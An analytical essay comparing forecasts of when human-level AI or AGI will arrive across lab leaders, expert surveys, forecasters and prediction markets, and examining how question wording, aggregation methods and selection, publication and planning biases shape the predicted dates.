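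Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a separate study in which the economist Ezra Karger and his colleagues asked 401 members of the public, 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 52 AI experts (27 in industry and 25 in policy) to judge three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The superforecasters again looked more cautious, leaning more towards slow progress than the AI experts did. Taken together, these results suggest that superforecasters and experts now hold similar views and that neither group is clearly ahead.

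### Forecasters disagree with each other

Metaculus users and the AI Futures Project give dates at least 15 years earlier than LEAP's superforecasters. In late July 2026, Metaculus users' forecast was October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a "weakly general" system, a less demanding milestone. The forecast for the general system had hardly moved since early 2026, when TechBullion reported a median of 2033 and a 25% chance by 2029.

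The AI Futures Project has pushed back its AGI forecast since publishing *AI 2027* in 2025. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the group's researchers judged in February 2026 that progress had been roughly two-thirds as fast as they had expected, and they moved their estimate of AGI's likely arrival to between 2029 and 2032. The group has since updated its timelines again, so this range shows its view only as of February.

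People who bet on AI thought AGI was less likely in the very near term than some lab leaders did. TechBullion reports that traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 9%. In January 2026, traders on Kalshi, another prediction market, gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030. Kalshi's figure covers only OpenAI, so the implied chance that any company would achieve AGI by then is at least 40%, fairly close to Hassabis's 50%.

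In 2015, futurists gave dates close to those of AGI researchers. Today's forecasters don't form a single group. Some still give dates close to those of AGI researchers, around 2030, while superforecasters give dates around 2047, closer to those of experts from other fields.

Mixing the groups can also create a false trend. TechBullion's headline says that AGI predictions fell from 2060 to 2033 in six years, but the first figure is described as an expert estimate and the second comes from Metaculus. Metaculus's own median was about 2070 in 2020 and later fell to 2033. Published researchers' estimate fell much less, from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in 2024.

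### Does the public expect human-level AI later?

Portfolio reports that the public predicted less progress than experts did in 71% of LEAP's forecasts. For example, the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. In the eighth wave, the public's date for AI that can usually complete eight-hour software tasks was 2037, seven years later than the experts'. The public's average on the Technological Richter Scale was 7.25, which is 0.81 below the experts'.

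However, the summary of that wave gives no date from the public for AGI itself, and people who expect slow progress on a technical measure may still expect human-level AI early. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults, and the median respondent gave a 54% chance that machines would outperform the typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks by 2028. In 2016, published AI researchers had given a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. The public's date was more than 30 years earlier, though for an easier definition.

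Karger and colleagues' results also suggest that the public is not the group that expects human-level AI latest. According to Klement, both the public and the AI experts were somewhat more inclined than superforecasters to expect rapid progress towards something like AGI by 2030.

One possible explanation is that the public answers broad questions about powerful AI differently from questions about particular measures. Its forecast for METR's measure at the end of 2026 was 3 hours, close to the experts' 3.4, and the two groups differed greatly only when LEAP asked when AI would reach eight hours. Americans may also have become more cautious since 2018. The surveys' questions differ too much to establish either explanation. LEAP is good evidence that the public expects slower progress on specific tasks, but it does not show that the public would give a later date for human-level AI.

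### Splits inside the groups

Some of the largest differences are between people in the same group. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents to the 2016 ESPAI who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI in about 30 years, while those who studied in North America expected it in about 74. This 44-year gap is more than twice the one AI Impacts found between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues also found that respondents from Asian universities expected HLMI significantly sooner.

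The number of respondents from each region can therefore affect a survey's overall date, much as the number of AGI participants affected the date in Müller and Bostrom's survey. But region cannot explain the early dates given by the four company leaders quoted above, because none of them studied in Asia.

Published researchers also disagree about whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development. The 2016 survey asked how likely it was that an argument for such an "intelligence explosion" was broadly correct. Half of the respondents put the chance at 40% or less, while 29% put it above 60%. In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was that the chance was about even. So the scepticism that interviewers heard from academics in 2025 already existed in 2016, but many published researchers did not share it.

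Profession seems to matter less than region. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the panel's first results, found no systematic differences between computer scientists, industry professionals, economists and policy professionals. This is surprising if working in the AI industry makes people expect human-level AI early. But "industry" covers many employers besides frontier labs, and the median LEAP expert still expected much less progress than the leaders of those labs did.

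Karger and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Klement describes the groups as having rather similar views of the three scenarios, with large disagreement inside each group. The groups differed more clearly about economic growth. Even if AI progress was rapid, only the AI industry specialists expected the economy to grow by more than 4% a year. A split between industry and other experts may therefore reflect different views about the economy as well as about when AI will reach human level.

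### Most of the dates are older than the newest models

Nearly all of these answers predate the AI models released in the summer and autumn of 2026. ESPAI's respondents answered in December 2024, so their forecast of 2042 was 21 months old when AI Impacts published it. The lab leaders' statements and the AI Futures Project's range date from the first months of 2026, and LEAP's eighth wave closed on 11 May. The Metaculus forecasts from late July could reflect only the earliest of the summer releases.

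LEAP's answers are fairly recent, but some panellists might have given earlier dates if they had answered a few weeks later. When the wave opened on 20 April, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took a human expert 1.5 hours. Experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, at 3.1 hours.

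A small poll by the news site Cybernews is the one survey in the table from after the summer. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, it questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports their answers as percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of people:

| When will AGI exist? | Share | People | Running total |
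|---|---|---|---|
| It already does | 22.3% | 23 | 23 |
| Within two years | 24.3% | 25 | 48 |
| In three to five years | 19.4% | 20 | 68 |
| Never | 3.9% | 4 | |
| Later, or another answer | 30.1% | 31 | |

The median person among the 103 expects AGI in three to five years, roughly between 2029 and 2031. If this group were representative of AI researchers in general, most of the gap between AI researchers and the lab leaders would have disappeared.

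The Cybernews poll probably overstates the change. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. HLMI has to do every task, including physical ones, and do them more cheaply than people. A respondent could therefore consistently believe that AGI, as the poll defined it, already exists and that HLMI will not arrive until the 2040s. The sample is also small, and people with strong views about AI may have been more willing to answer.

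Some answers are also hard to reconcile. Fifty-four respondents said that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, but all but 35 said that it already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 19 people said both. They may expect the breakthrough soon, or they may not have thought about the two questions together.

The poll shows that some published researchers are now as optimistic as the most optimistic lab leaders. Of the 103 researchers, 23 think AGI has already arrived, so there is no visible gap between the groups' earliest predictions. The gap is large among the latest predictions, since four researchers think AGI will never arrive, while the latest date from the four company leaders is 2030. AI Impacts found a similar widening from the earliest predictions to the latest in 2015, though four executives are far too few to show what the most cautious people inside the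 labs believe.

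## How much of the gap comes from the question rather than the group?

Rewording a question can move one group's predicted date for human-level AI by more than the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. In the 2024 round of ESPAI, published AI researchers predicted full automation of labor 56 years later than HLMI, though the two descriptions mean almost the same thing. That difference is about three times the 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers that AI Impacts reported in 2015.

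Wording can't fully explain the gap between the groups, because AGI researchers still gave earlier dates when Kruel, and separately Müller and Bostrom, asked everyone much the same question. It is harder to judge how much wording contributes to the gap in 2026, because the lab leaders and the survey respondents were predicting when different things would happen.

### Every task or every occupation

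AI Impacts randomly assigns each ESPAI respondent one of two questions about human-level AI, either on HLMI or on full automation of labor. HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labor exists when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both questions include instructions to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "[t]hink feasibility, not adoption."

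The date for full automation should hardly be later than the date for HLMI. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job. Full automation might even come slightly earlier, since it only requires that the machines could be built. Yet respondents have put it decades later in every round:

| Round | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Difference in years |
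|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The difference recurs in four rounds, so chance is not a plausible explanation. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one about full automation. The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

Answers to the two questions can also move in opposite directions. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the one for full automation moved 28 years later.

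Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the dates differ so much, and Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey team is also unsure. The questions asked before the one about full automation may have contributed. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and predicted its date. Thinking about such a difficult case may have led them to give a later date for all occupations. That later date is not necessarily less accurate, because people answering the HLMI question may have forgotten about the hardest tasks.

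Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major negative disruption, so people answering the other question might allow for a war or an economic collapse. But the 2023 HLMI curve reaches 80% in about 2110. For disruption alone to lower this to 50% in 2116, respondents would need to think there was a nearly 40% chance that it had prevented full automation (1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375). That seems too high for disruption to explain the whole difference, though a smaller chance could explain part of it.

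Some respondents may also have thought about adoption, although the question explicitly excludes it. Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed the forecasting literature, describe full automation as requiring "economic deployment", and respondents could have read the question the same way. Other respondents may think that an occupation involves more than its separate tasks.

If the respondents meant both dates literally, they would expect a very strange future. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asks whether they imagine AI that does everything better than people and then goes unused for several generations.

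Grace and colleagues made a third estimate by asking respondents how much of the progress towards human-level performance in their own area had happened since they started working in it, then extrapolating at the same rate. The median result was 19 years from 2023, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation. However, this method doesn't account for any acceleration, and reaching human level in one area is easier than in all of them.

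### Asking for a year or a probability

The form of the answer matters too. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, half of the people who answered the HLMI question gave the number of years until they thought there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it existing. The other half gave the probability that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. If people had settled views, the two sets of answers would lie on roughly the same curve.

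Grace and colleagues found that respondents asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Counting from 2023, those dates are 2040 and 2057. This 17-year difference, which comes only from how the question was asked, is almost as large as the 18-year gap AI Impacts found between AGI researchers and other AI researchers.

The effect is also visible in the individual answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives these medians for the 2023 survey:

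| What respondents estimated | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

The median person who gave years saw a 50% chance of HLMI in 20 years, while the median person who gave probabilities saw only a 30% chance by then and did not reach 50% until 40 years.

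Asking for years instead of probabilities also produces earlier forecasts on narrower questions. When respondents were asked how likely it was that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When they were asked in what year the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

Kruel asked for years, as did Müller and Bostrom, so the best date from the 2023 survey to compare with theirs is 2040. The reported date of 2047 combines both kinds of answer, which makes the published researchers look about seven years more cautious than they would in a survey that asked only for years.

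### Combining many answers into one date

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each ESPAI respondent's three points, then averages the resulting curves. Each curve starts at zero and rises towards 100%, and its shape depends on two adjustable numbers.

A curve with two adjustable numbers usually cannot pass exactly through three points. In one case Adamczewski examined, the respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve reached 99.98% by then. Most fits are closer than this, and replacing them with curves that pass through all three points barely changes the combined result.

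Taking the median height of the curves instead of the mean matters more. Suppose five people give the following chances of human-level AI by three dates:

| Year | The five answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 0%, 0%, 5%, 40%, 80% | 25% | 5% |
| 2060 | 5%, 20%, 45%, 85%, 95% | 50% | 45% |
| 2100 | 10%, 60%, 95%, 100%, 100% | 73% | 95% |

Two optimists raise the mean in 2040 and two sceptics lower it in 2100, but the mean and median nearly agree around the middle. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real data. The median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, but the year with a 50% chance is almost the same on both curves, for HLMI and for full automation.

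Combining the two questions, however, makes the 50% date much later. Adamczewski gives the HLMI and full automation answers equal weight and takes the median. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The original method, applied to HLMI alone, gives 2031, 2047 and 2110.

Other ways of pooling forecasts are sensitive to extreme answers. The mean number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310, although the median was 20. For full automation, the mean was over 780,000 years. The geometric mean of odds gives more weight to very small and very large probabilities. It would combine forecasts of 0.1% and 10% into about 1%, where a simple average gives about 5%. But many of the fitted curves give probabilities indistinguishable from 0% or 100% in a given year, and a single such value can determine the result.

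Adamczewski is moderately confident that combining the questions is an improvement but has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. One objection to the combined date is that it answers neither question. He replies that people will remember a single number anyway, and that publishing two lets them pick the one that suits them.

Some evidence suggests that people mostly report only one of the two dates. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of them. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Grace (2022) says in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that her headline figure was "biasedly not including" the answers about full automation.

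The choice of question greatly affects the gap between published researchers and lab leaders. Hassabis's date of 2030 is 12 years before the researchers' date for HLMI (2042) but 68 years before their date for full automation (2098).

### Dates that assume AGI will arrive

LEAP's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. ESPAI's HLMI question has no such condition, so the two surveys' medians are not directly comparable.

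To remove the assumption from the LEAP date, multiply the two probabilities:

chance of AGI by a given year = 0.80 × chance by that year if AGI arrives before 2100

For the left side to equal 50%, the chance on the right must be 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Since 62.5% is halfway between these percentages, a straight line between the two points gives the middle of 2057. The same calculation works for other percentages:

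| Chance | Date if AGI arrives before 2100 | Conditional chance needed | Date without the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2039 | 31.25% | About 2042 |
| 50% | 2050 | 62.5% | About 2057 |
| 75% | 2065 | 93.75% | About 2091 |

The correction grows from 3 years to 26, so leaving it out would hide much of the caution at the late end of the forecast. The last date is very rough because it is read off a straight line from 75% in 2065 to 100% in 2100.

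These dates also interpolate between group medians. The 80%, 2039, 2050 and 2065 are medians of separate answers, and no single expert may have given all four. With the individual answers, one could calculate each expert's unconditional date and then take the median, which might not be 2057. For example, anyone who gave AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving before 2100 would have a date after 2100.

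The correction widens the gap between LEAP's experts and the published researchers in ESPAI from 8 years to 15. If the superforecasters' conditional curve has a similar shape to the experts', the correction moves the superforecasters' date from 2047 to about 2054 and leaves the gap between the two LEAP groups about the same.

### Predicting what a panel will say

An earlier LEAP question shows that even the people running a survey can easily lose track of what they asked. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each in 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

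*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, originally presented the result as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and contrasted it with lab leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029. The blogger titotal pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability that something will happen. A footnote in the white paper had described a third question, about the probability of what panellists would choose.

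titotal shows the difference with an imaginary forecaster who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. This person thinks the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid and 20% likely to choose it otherwise. For the question about vote shares, suppose that 86 out of 100 panellists would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and 20 would if it were not. (These numbers are close to titotal's, converted to a panel of 100.) The right answer then depends on the question:

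| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | The forecaster's own belief | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20% | 35% |

The last answer is the best one if the survey team scores forecasts by their squared error, as LEAP did. If it scored them by the size of the error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. Under squared-error scoring, a careful forecaster who had the same view of the panel but answered 23% would see less than a 5% chance of rapid progress, since (23 − 20) / (86 − 20) is about 0.045.

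Most panellists probably did not do this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster later admitted to misreading it. Some may have given their own probability of rapid progress and others a predicted vote share, so it is unclear what the reported 23% measures.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the white paper, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, defended the question's design on the grounds that people may not agree in 2030 about how fast progress was, but the institute can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. He also said that each of the white paper's five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts that the error does not invalidate the rest of the work, but would ask directly for the probability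 of rapid progress and use separate questions for scoring.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, which Metaculus forecasters did not expect to work reliably until 2032. Respondents may have predicted more progress than they would have if the scale had started with a less ambitious scenario.

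LEAP asks forecasters when more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. Forecasters who expect the panel to recognise AGI a few years late will give later dates than they would for the arrival of AGI itself.

### What counts as human-level AI?

The lab leaders' dates, the Metaculus forecast and the survey dates all have different targets:

| Source of the date | What AI has to do | Physical work | Cost limit |
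|---|---|---|---|
| Lab leaders | Reach AGI or match people at most professional work, in each speaker's own sense | Usually unspecified | Usually unspecified |
| Metaculus | Pass a fixed list of tests with a single system | Yes, including assembling a model car | None |
| LEAP | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks | No | Up to five times the cost of human labour |
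| ESPAI (HLMI) | Do every task better than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than human workers |

LEAP also requires the system to be commercially available. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives a somewhat different definition, in which AI must beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

Lab leaders who define human-level AI as doing "most professional work" are predicting an easier milestone than either survey asked about, which probably explains some of their earlier dates. LEAP also leaves out physical work, and its experts still gave 2050, so that exclusion does not explain the rest of the difference.

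LEAP's experts gave a later date than ESPAI's published researchers gave for HLMI. The definitions should make LEAP's date earlier, since HLMI has to do physical work and be cheaper than people. In this case, the difference in definitions may make the disagreement look smaller than it is.

The Metaculus question is harder to compare with the others because a system might pass every test on its list and still be unable to do many jobs, or it might do most office work and fail the model car test.

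### How to make two dates comparable

It helps to work through the differences between two forecasts in order before calculating a gap or correcting either forecast for bias. For example, the published researchers gave 2042 for HLMI and the LEAP experts gave 2050 for AGI, an apparent gap of 8 years.

1. **Compare the definitions.** Check the range of tasks, the standard of performance, the cost limit and who decides whether AI has met the definition. If one target is harder, its date should be later. HLMI is harder in most respects, so a fair comparison would probably widen the gap.
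2. **Use the same probability.** Take the year with a 50% chance from both groups. A lab leader's "possibly by 2027" is not a median.
3. **Remove any conditions.** Taking out the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100 moves LEAP's date to about 2057 and the gap to 15 years. The HLMI date still assumes that science continues undisrupted, so without that assumption it would be somewhat later.
4. **Match the form of the answers.** LEAP asked for years. ESPAI mixes years and probabilities, and using only the years would probably make its date several years earlier.
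5. **Combine the answers in the same way.** Ideally, calculate a date for each person and take the median in both groups.
6. **Check when people answered.** ESPAI's respondents answered in December 2024 and LEAP's in spring 2026. The published researchers' dates had been moving earlier, so they might have given an earlier date by 2026.
7. **Try another wording.** If the group has answered a similar question, calculate the gap again. Using 2098 for full automation makes the LEAP experts 41 years earlier than the published researchers, when they had been 15 years later.

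The order of the two groups therefore depends on which ESPAI question is used, so these surveys cannot show which group expects human-level AI sooner.

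## Which biases could make people close to AGI predict early?

Wording can't fully explain why AGI researchers predict human-level AI earlier than other AI researchers do, so some of the gap must come from differences between the two groups. Optimists may be more likely to go into AGI research, and people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to say so in public. AGI researchers may also underestimate how long their own work will take, or benefit from giving early dates. Other biases could make outsiders predict dates that are too late.

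### Optimists may choose the field

Selection can bias a group's predictions even if none of its members reasons badly. AI Impacts treats a forecast as a mixture of what a person knows about AI and other influences, such as general optimism and ideas about the history of technology. In a large population, these other influences might make some people's dates too early and others' too late, but leave the median date correct. If the people with early dates are more eager to work on AGI, the median date in the field will be too early.

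The size of the bias depends on how selective the field is. If it draws only the most optimistic fraction p of the population, then half the field, or p/2 of the population, predicts a date earlier than the field's median, and nobody outside the field does. The field's median is therefore the p/2 quantile of the whole population's forecasts, and the median of the people who stay out is the (1 + p)/2 quantile.

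In this invented example, the correct date is 2070 and the population's forecasts follow a normal curve around it with a standard deviation of 15 years:

| Share of the population that joins | Field's median | Outsiders' median | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soonest 50% | 2060 (25th percentile) | 2080 (75th percentile) | 20 |
| Soonest 20% | 2051 (10th percentile) | 2074 (60th percentile) | 23 |
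| Soonest 10% | 2045 (5th percentile) | 2072 (55th percentile) | 27 |

If half the population joins the field, insiders and outsiders are equally wrong. If only a tenth joins, the field's median prediction is 25 years too early and the outsiders' is only 2 years too late. AGI researchers are far fewer than the people they are compared with, so AI Impacts thinks most of the bias is in the AGI researchers' predictions.

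Real career choices are less strict. If people in the sooner half of the population were three times as likely to join the field as people in the later half, the sooner half would make up three quarters of the field. The field's median prediction would then be at the population's 33rd percentile, about 6 years too early.

Selection can also happen twice. Suppose that AI as a whole draws the sooner half of the population and AGI research draws the soonest fifth of those people. The AGI researchers are then the soonest tenth of the population, with a median of 2045, and the other AI researchers have a median of 2062. The gap between them is 17 years, but the AGI researchers are 25 years too early, because the other AI researchers are 8 years too early themselves. (The 17 years is close to the real gap of 18 only because of the numbers chosen here.)

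These biases apply to forecasts that rest on personal judgement. The forecaster's temperament has less influence on a date produced by an explicit method that others can check. AI Impacts thinks predictions about AI depend heavily on judgement.

In the 2015 collection, AGI researchers and futurists predicted human-level AI earliest, other AI researchers later and "others" probably latest. This order fits the selection model, but AI Impacts accepts that expertise could produce it too. A better test would use forecasts people made before they chose a career, but the collection contains only later ones.

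LEAP's first results are some evidence against strong selection of optimists into AI as a whole. If optimism led people into the field, computer scientists should expect faster progress than economists do, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no systematic difference between the two groups. Selection into AGI research could still be strong, because few people would spend a career trying to build AGI if they thought it was a century away, whereas someone can work on image recognition without any view about human-level AI.

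### Can the bias be larger than the gap?

AI Impacts argues that selection bias is probably no larger than the gaps between the groups, which are roughly two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers and several more between AI researchers and "others". It reasons that several things could make AGI researchers' predictions earlier and few obvious things could make them later, so selection bias can explain at most the whole gap.

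However, AI Impacts adds in passing that expertise could move dates in either direction, and this creates an exception to its limit. Ignoring other biases:

gap = effect of selection + effect of expertise

Both effects are positive if they make AGI researchers' dates earlier. For a gap of 18 years:

| What expertise does to AGI researchers' dates | Effect of selection |
|---|---|
| Makes them 10 years earlier | 8 years |
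| Nothing | 18 years |
| Makes them 7 years later | 25 years |

In the last row, working on AGI teaches people how hard it is to build, so they push their predicted dates 7 years later. Those dates are still 18 years earlier than other AI researchers' dates, so they must have been 25 years earlier to begin with.

Some answers to ESPAI suggest that familiarity can make people more cautious. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about four occupations, and the researchers expected their own to become automatable last, after truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons. When respondents named a job that would be among the last of all, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the life, physical and social sciences (77). People may notice more difficulties in work they know well, though professional pride could also explain these answers.

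However, respondents' dates for HLMI did not vary significantly with time in the field or number of citations. These comparisons covered only 208 and 229 people, and measured general experience in AI rather than experience of trying to build AGI. AI Impacts' limit is therefore a reasonable guess, but the selection bias could be larger.

### Who speaks in public

People who expect human-level AI soon may also be more likely to publish a prediction. These are the main rows of AI Impacts' comparison between surveys and public statements:

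| Survey | Group | Median in statements | Median in survey | Survey compared with statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel's interviews | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | 2 years earlier |
| AGI conference, 2009 | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | 7 years later |
| Kruel's interviews | Other AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | 11 years later |
| Dartmouth conference, 2006 | AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | Within the range |
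| Bainbridge | Others | 2062 | 2085 | 23 years later |

The average of the four exact differences is about 10 years, which matches AI Impacts' rough estimate of a decade. But it depends heavily on the last row, which uses 2062 as the median for statements by "others". With AI Impacts' other figure, 2101, the Bainbridge survey would be 16 years earlier than the statements, and the average difference would be zero. Counting Kruel's interviews as both surveys and statements may also hide part of any real difference.

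There are still good reasons to expect some publication bias. AI Impacts (2015) points out that people tend to state beliefs they think others don't share. For example, a web search finds more pages claiming that homeopathy works than pages denying it, though most people probably don't believe in it. This habit would favour very late predictions as well as very early ones.

Careless recording can add to the bias. The original MIRI collection included several predictions from a group whose members had apparently been offered three answers: within 70 years, much later, or never. The collectors recorded "within 70 years" as a prediction of exactly 70 years and ignored the other two answers, so the entries mostly reflected the number in the question.

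Publication bias is a poor explanation for the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. It would have to affect AGI researchers more, but the table suggests the opposite. AGI researchers' survey dates are close to their public ones, while the other AI researchers' survey date is 11 years later than their public one. Removing the bias would probably widen the gap.

The bias matters more in 2026, because the lab leaders volunteered their dates while the published researchers answered a survey. Other lab employees who speak publicly are not a random sample either. In 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research released video interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found them through its own contacts and says those who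 agreed were mainly people with something to say. Members of safety teams were overrepresented. The interviews are mostly about extinction risk, but predicted dates collected this way would have the same problem.

### Who answers surveys

Surveys have their own selection problem, because most people invited don't respond. ESPAI's response rate was 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. Grace and colleagues say this is normal for a large survey of experts. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and suggested that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people get about 10%.

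A low response rate biases the result only if the people who answer have different views from those who don't. To make this less likely, the ESPAI team in 2023 offered respondents $50, sent at least four reminders, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Few people left after seeing what the survey was about. Of the 3,270 people who opened it, 15% answered nothing, but 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end.

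The team also compared random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not, using public information about them:

| Group | Participation |
|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited |
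| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited |

Of these differences, only the one for Asia clearly affects the predicted date of HLMI. Respondents who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey concludes that an unbiased sample would have given an earlier date. People who had studied in Asia made up about 39% of the regional comparison. If they had responded at the average rate, they would have made up about 46%, and shifting 7% of the sample by 11 years would make the average date less than a year earlier.

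AGI enthusiasts could also have distorted the result, since they have more reason to answer. However, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Even if all of them had given dates earlier than the median, removing them would only move the median to what had been the 54th percentile. People can also refuse to answer because of their opinions. The *FAQ* mentions an informal poll in which such refusals might account for about 10% of non-respondents, though Katja Grace, who wrote the *FAQ*, doubts that the share is that high.

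These checks cover only people who were invited to take the survey. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey team attributes the likely shortage of frontier-lab researchers to their companies publishing less and less at the venues from which ESPAI takes its names. Better response rates can't fix this. If these researchers expect human-level AI as early as their employers do, the shortage makes the survey's predicted date too late and exaggerates the gap between published researchers' predictions and the labs'.

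Even if the sample left out many lab researchers, the predicted date might not change much. If they should have made up 10% of the sample and would have given HLMI a 90% chance by 2042, including them would raise the average chance by that year from 50% to 54%. On the 2023 curve, which rises from 20% in 2031 to 50% in 2047, four percentage points correspond to about two years, compared with the 12 years between the published researchers' date and Hassabis's.

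### Underestimating one's own work

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, even when similar projects have overrun before. In a classic study, *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their final-year theses:

| Prediction or result | Average number of days |
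|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 |
| Realistic prediction | 33.9 |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

On average, the students took longer than their worst-case prediction, and only about 30% finished by the date they realistically expected. Buehler and his colleagues also found that people did not underestimate how long other people's tasks would take. When people predicted how long their own tasks would take, they thought about their plan and paid little attention to how long earlier tasks had taken.

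If this result carries over to AI, people building AGI will predict it too early, while people only watching will not. The students took 1.64 times as long as they had predicted. If the AGI researchers underestimated by the same proportion, the 21 years between 2012 and their median date would become 34, which would account for most of the gap between them and other AI researchers.

But a thesis has one author, a clear end and usually a plan, while no AGI researcher in 2012 had a plan for the whole route to human-level AI. The forecasts were also about when anyone would get there, so the researchers were partly predicting other people's work. Participants in Buehler's study did not underestimate how long other people would take. The planning fallacy probably applies better to today's lab leaders, who run some of the projects they make predictions about. Musk's date, for example, depended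 on how fast his own company could expand.

Other AI researchers also build AI, so they might also commit the planning fallacy, though to a lesser degree. Their predicted dates have moved later, as the fallacy would suggest, but only for narrow tasks. According to Grace and colleagues, respondents to later surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 ESPAI and earlier dates for 3. Over the same period, the date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier. The respondents also changed between surveys, so this is weak evidence of a planning fallacy.

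### Money and prestige

Predicting that AGI will arrive soon can help a company raise money and recruit staff. Investors have less reason to fund a lab that expects AGI in 2080 than one that expects it in 2030. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies investing most in AI are often the ones that predict AGI soonest. The reasoning can become circular if a company's forecast attracts investment and people then treat that investment as evidence for the forecast.

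The companies are risking enormous sums, which suggests that they believe their own forecasts but does not show that their leaders think an early date is likely. Sarma and colleagues point out that a company might also spend heavily because it fears that a competitor will build AGI first. Even a fairly small chance that AGI is near could justify that spending.

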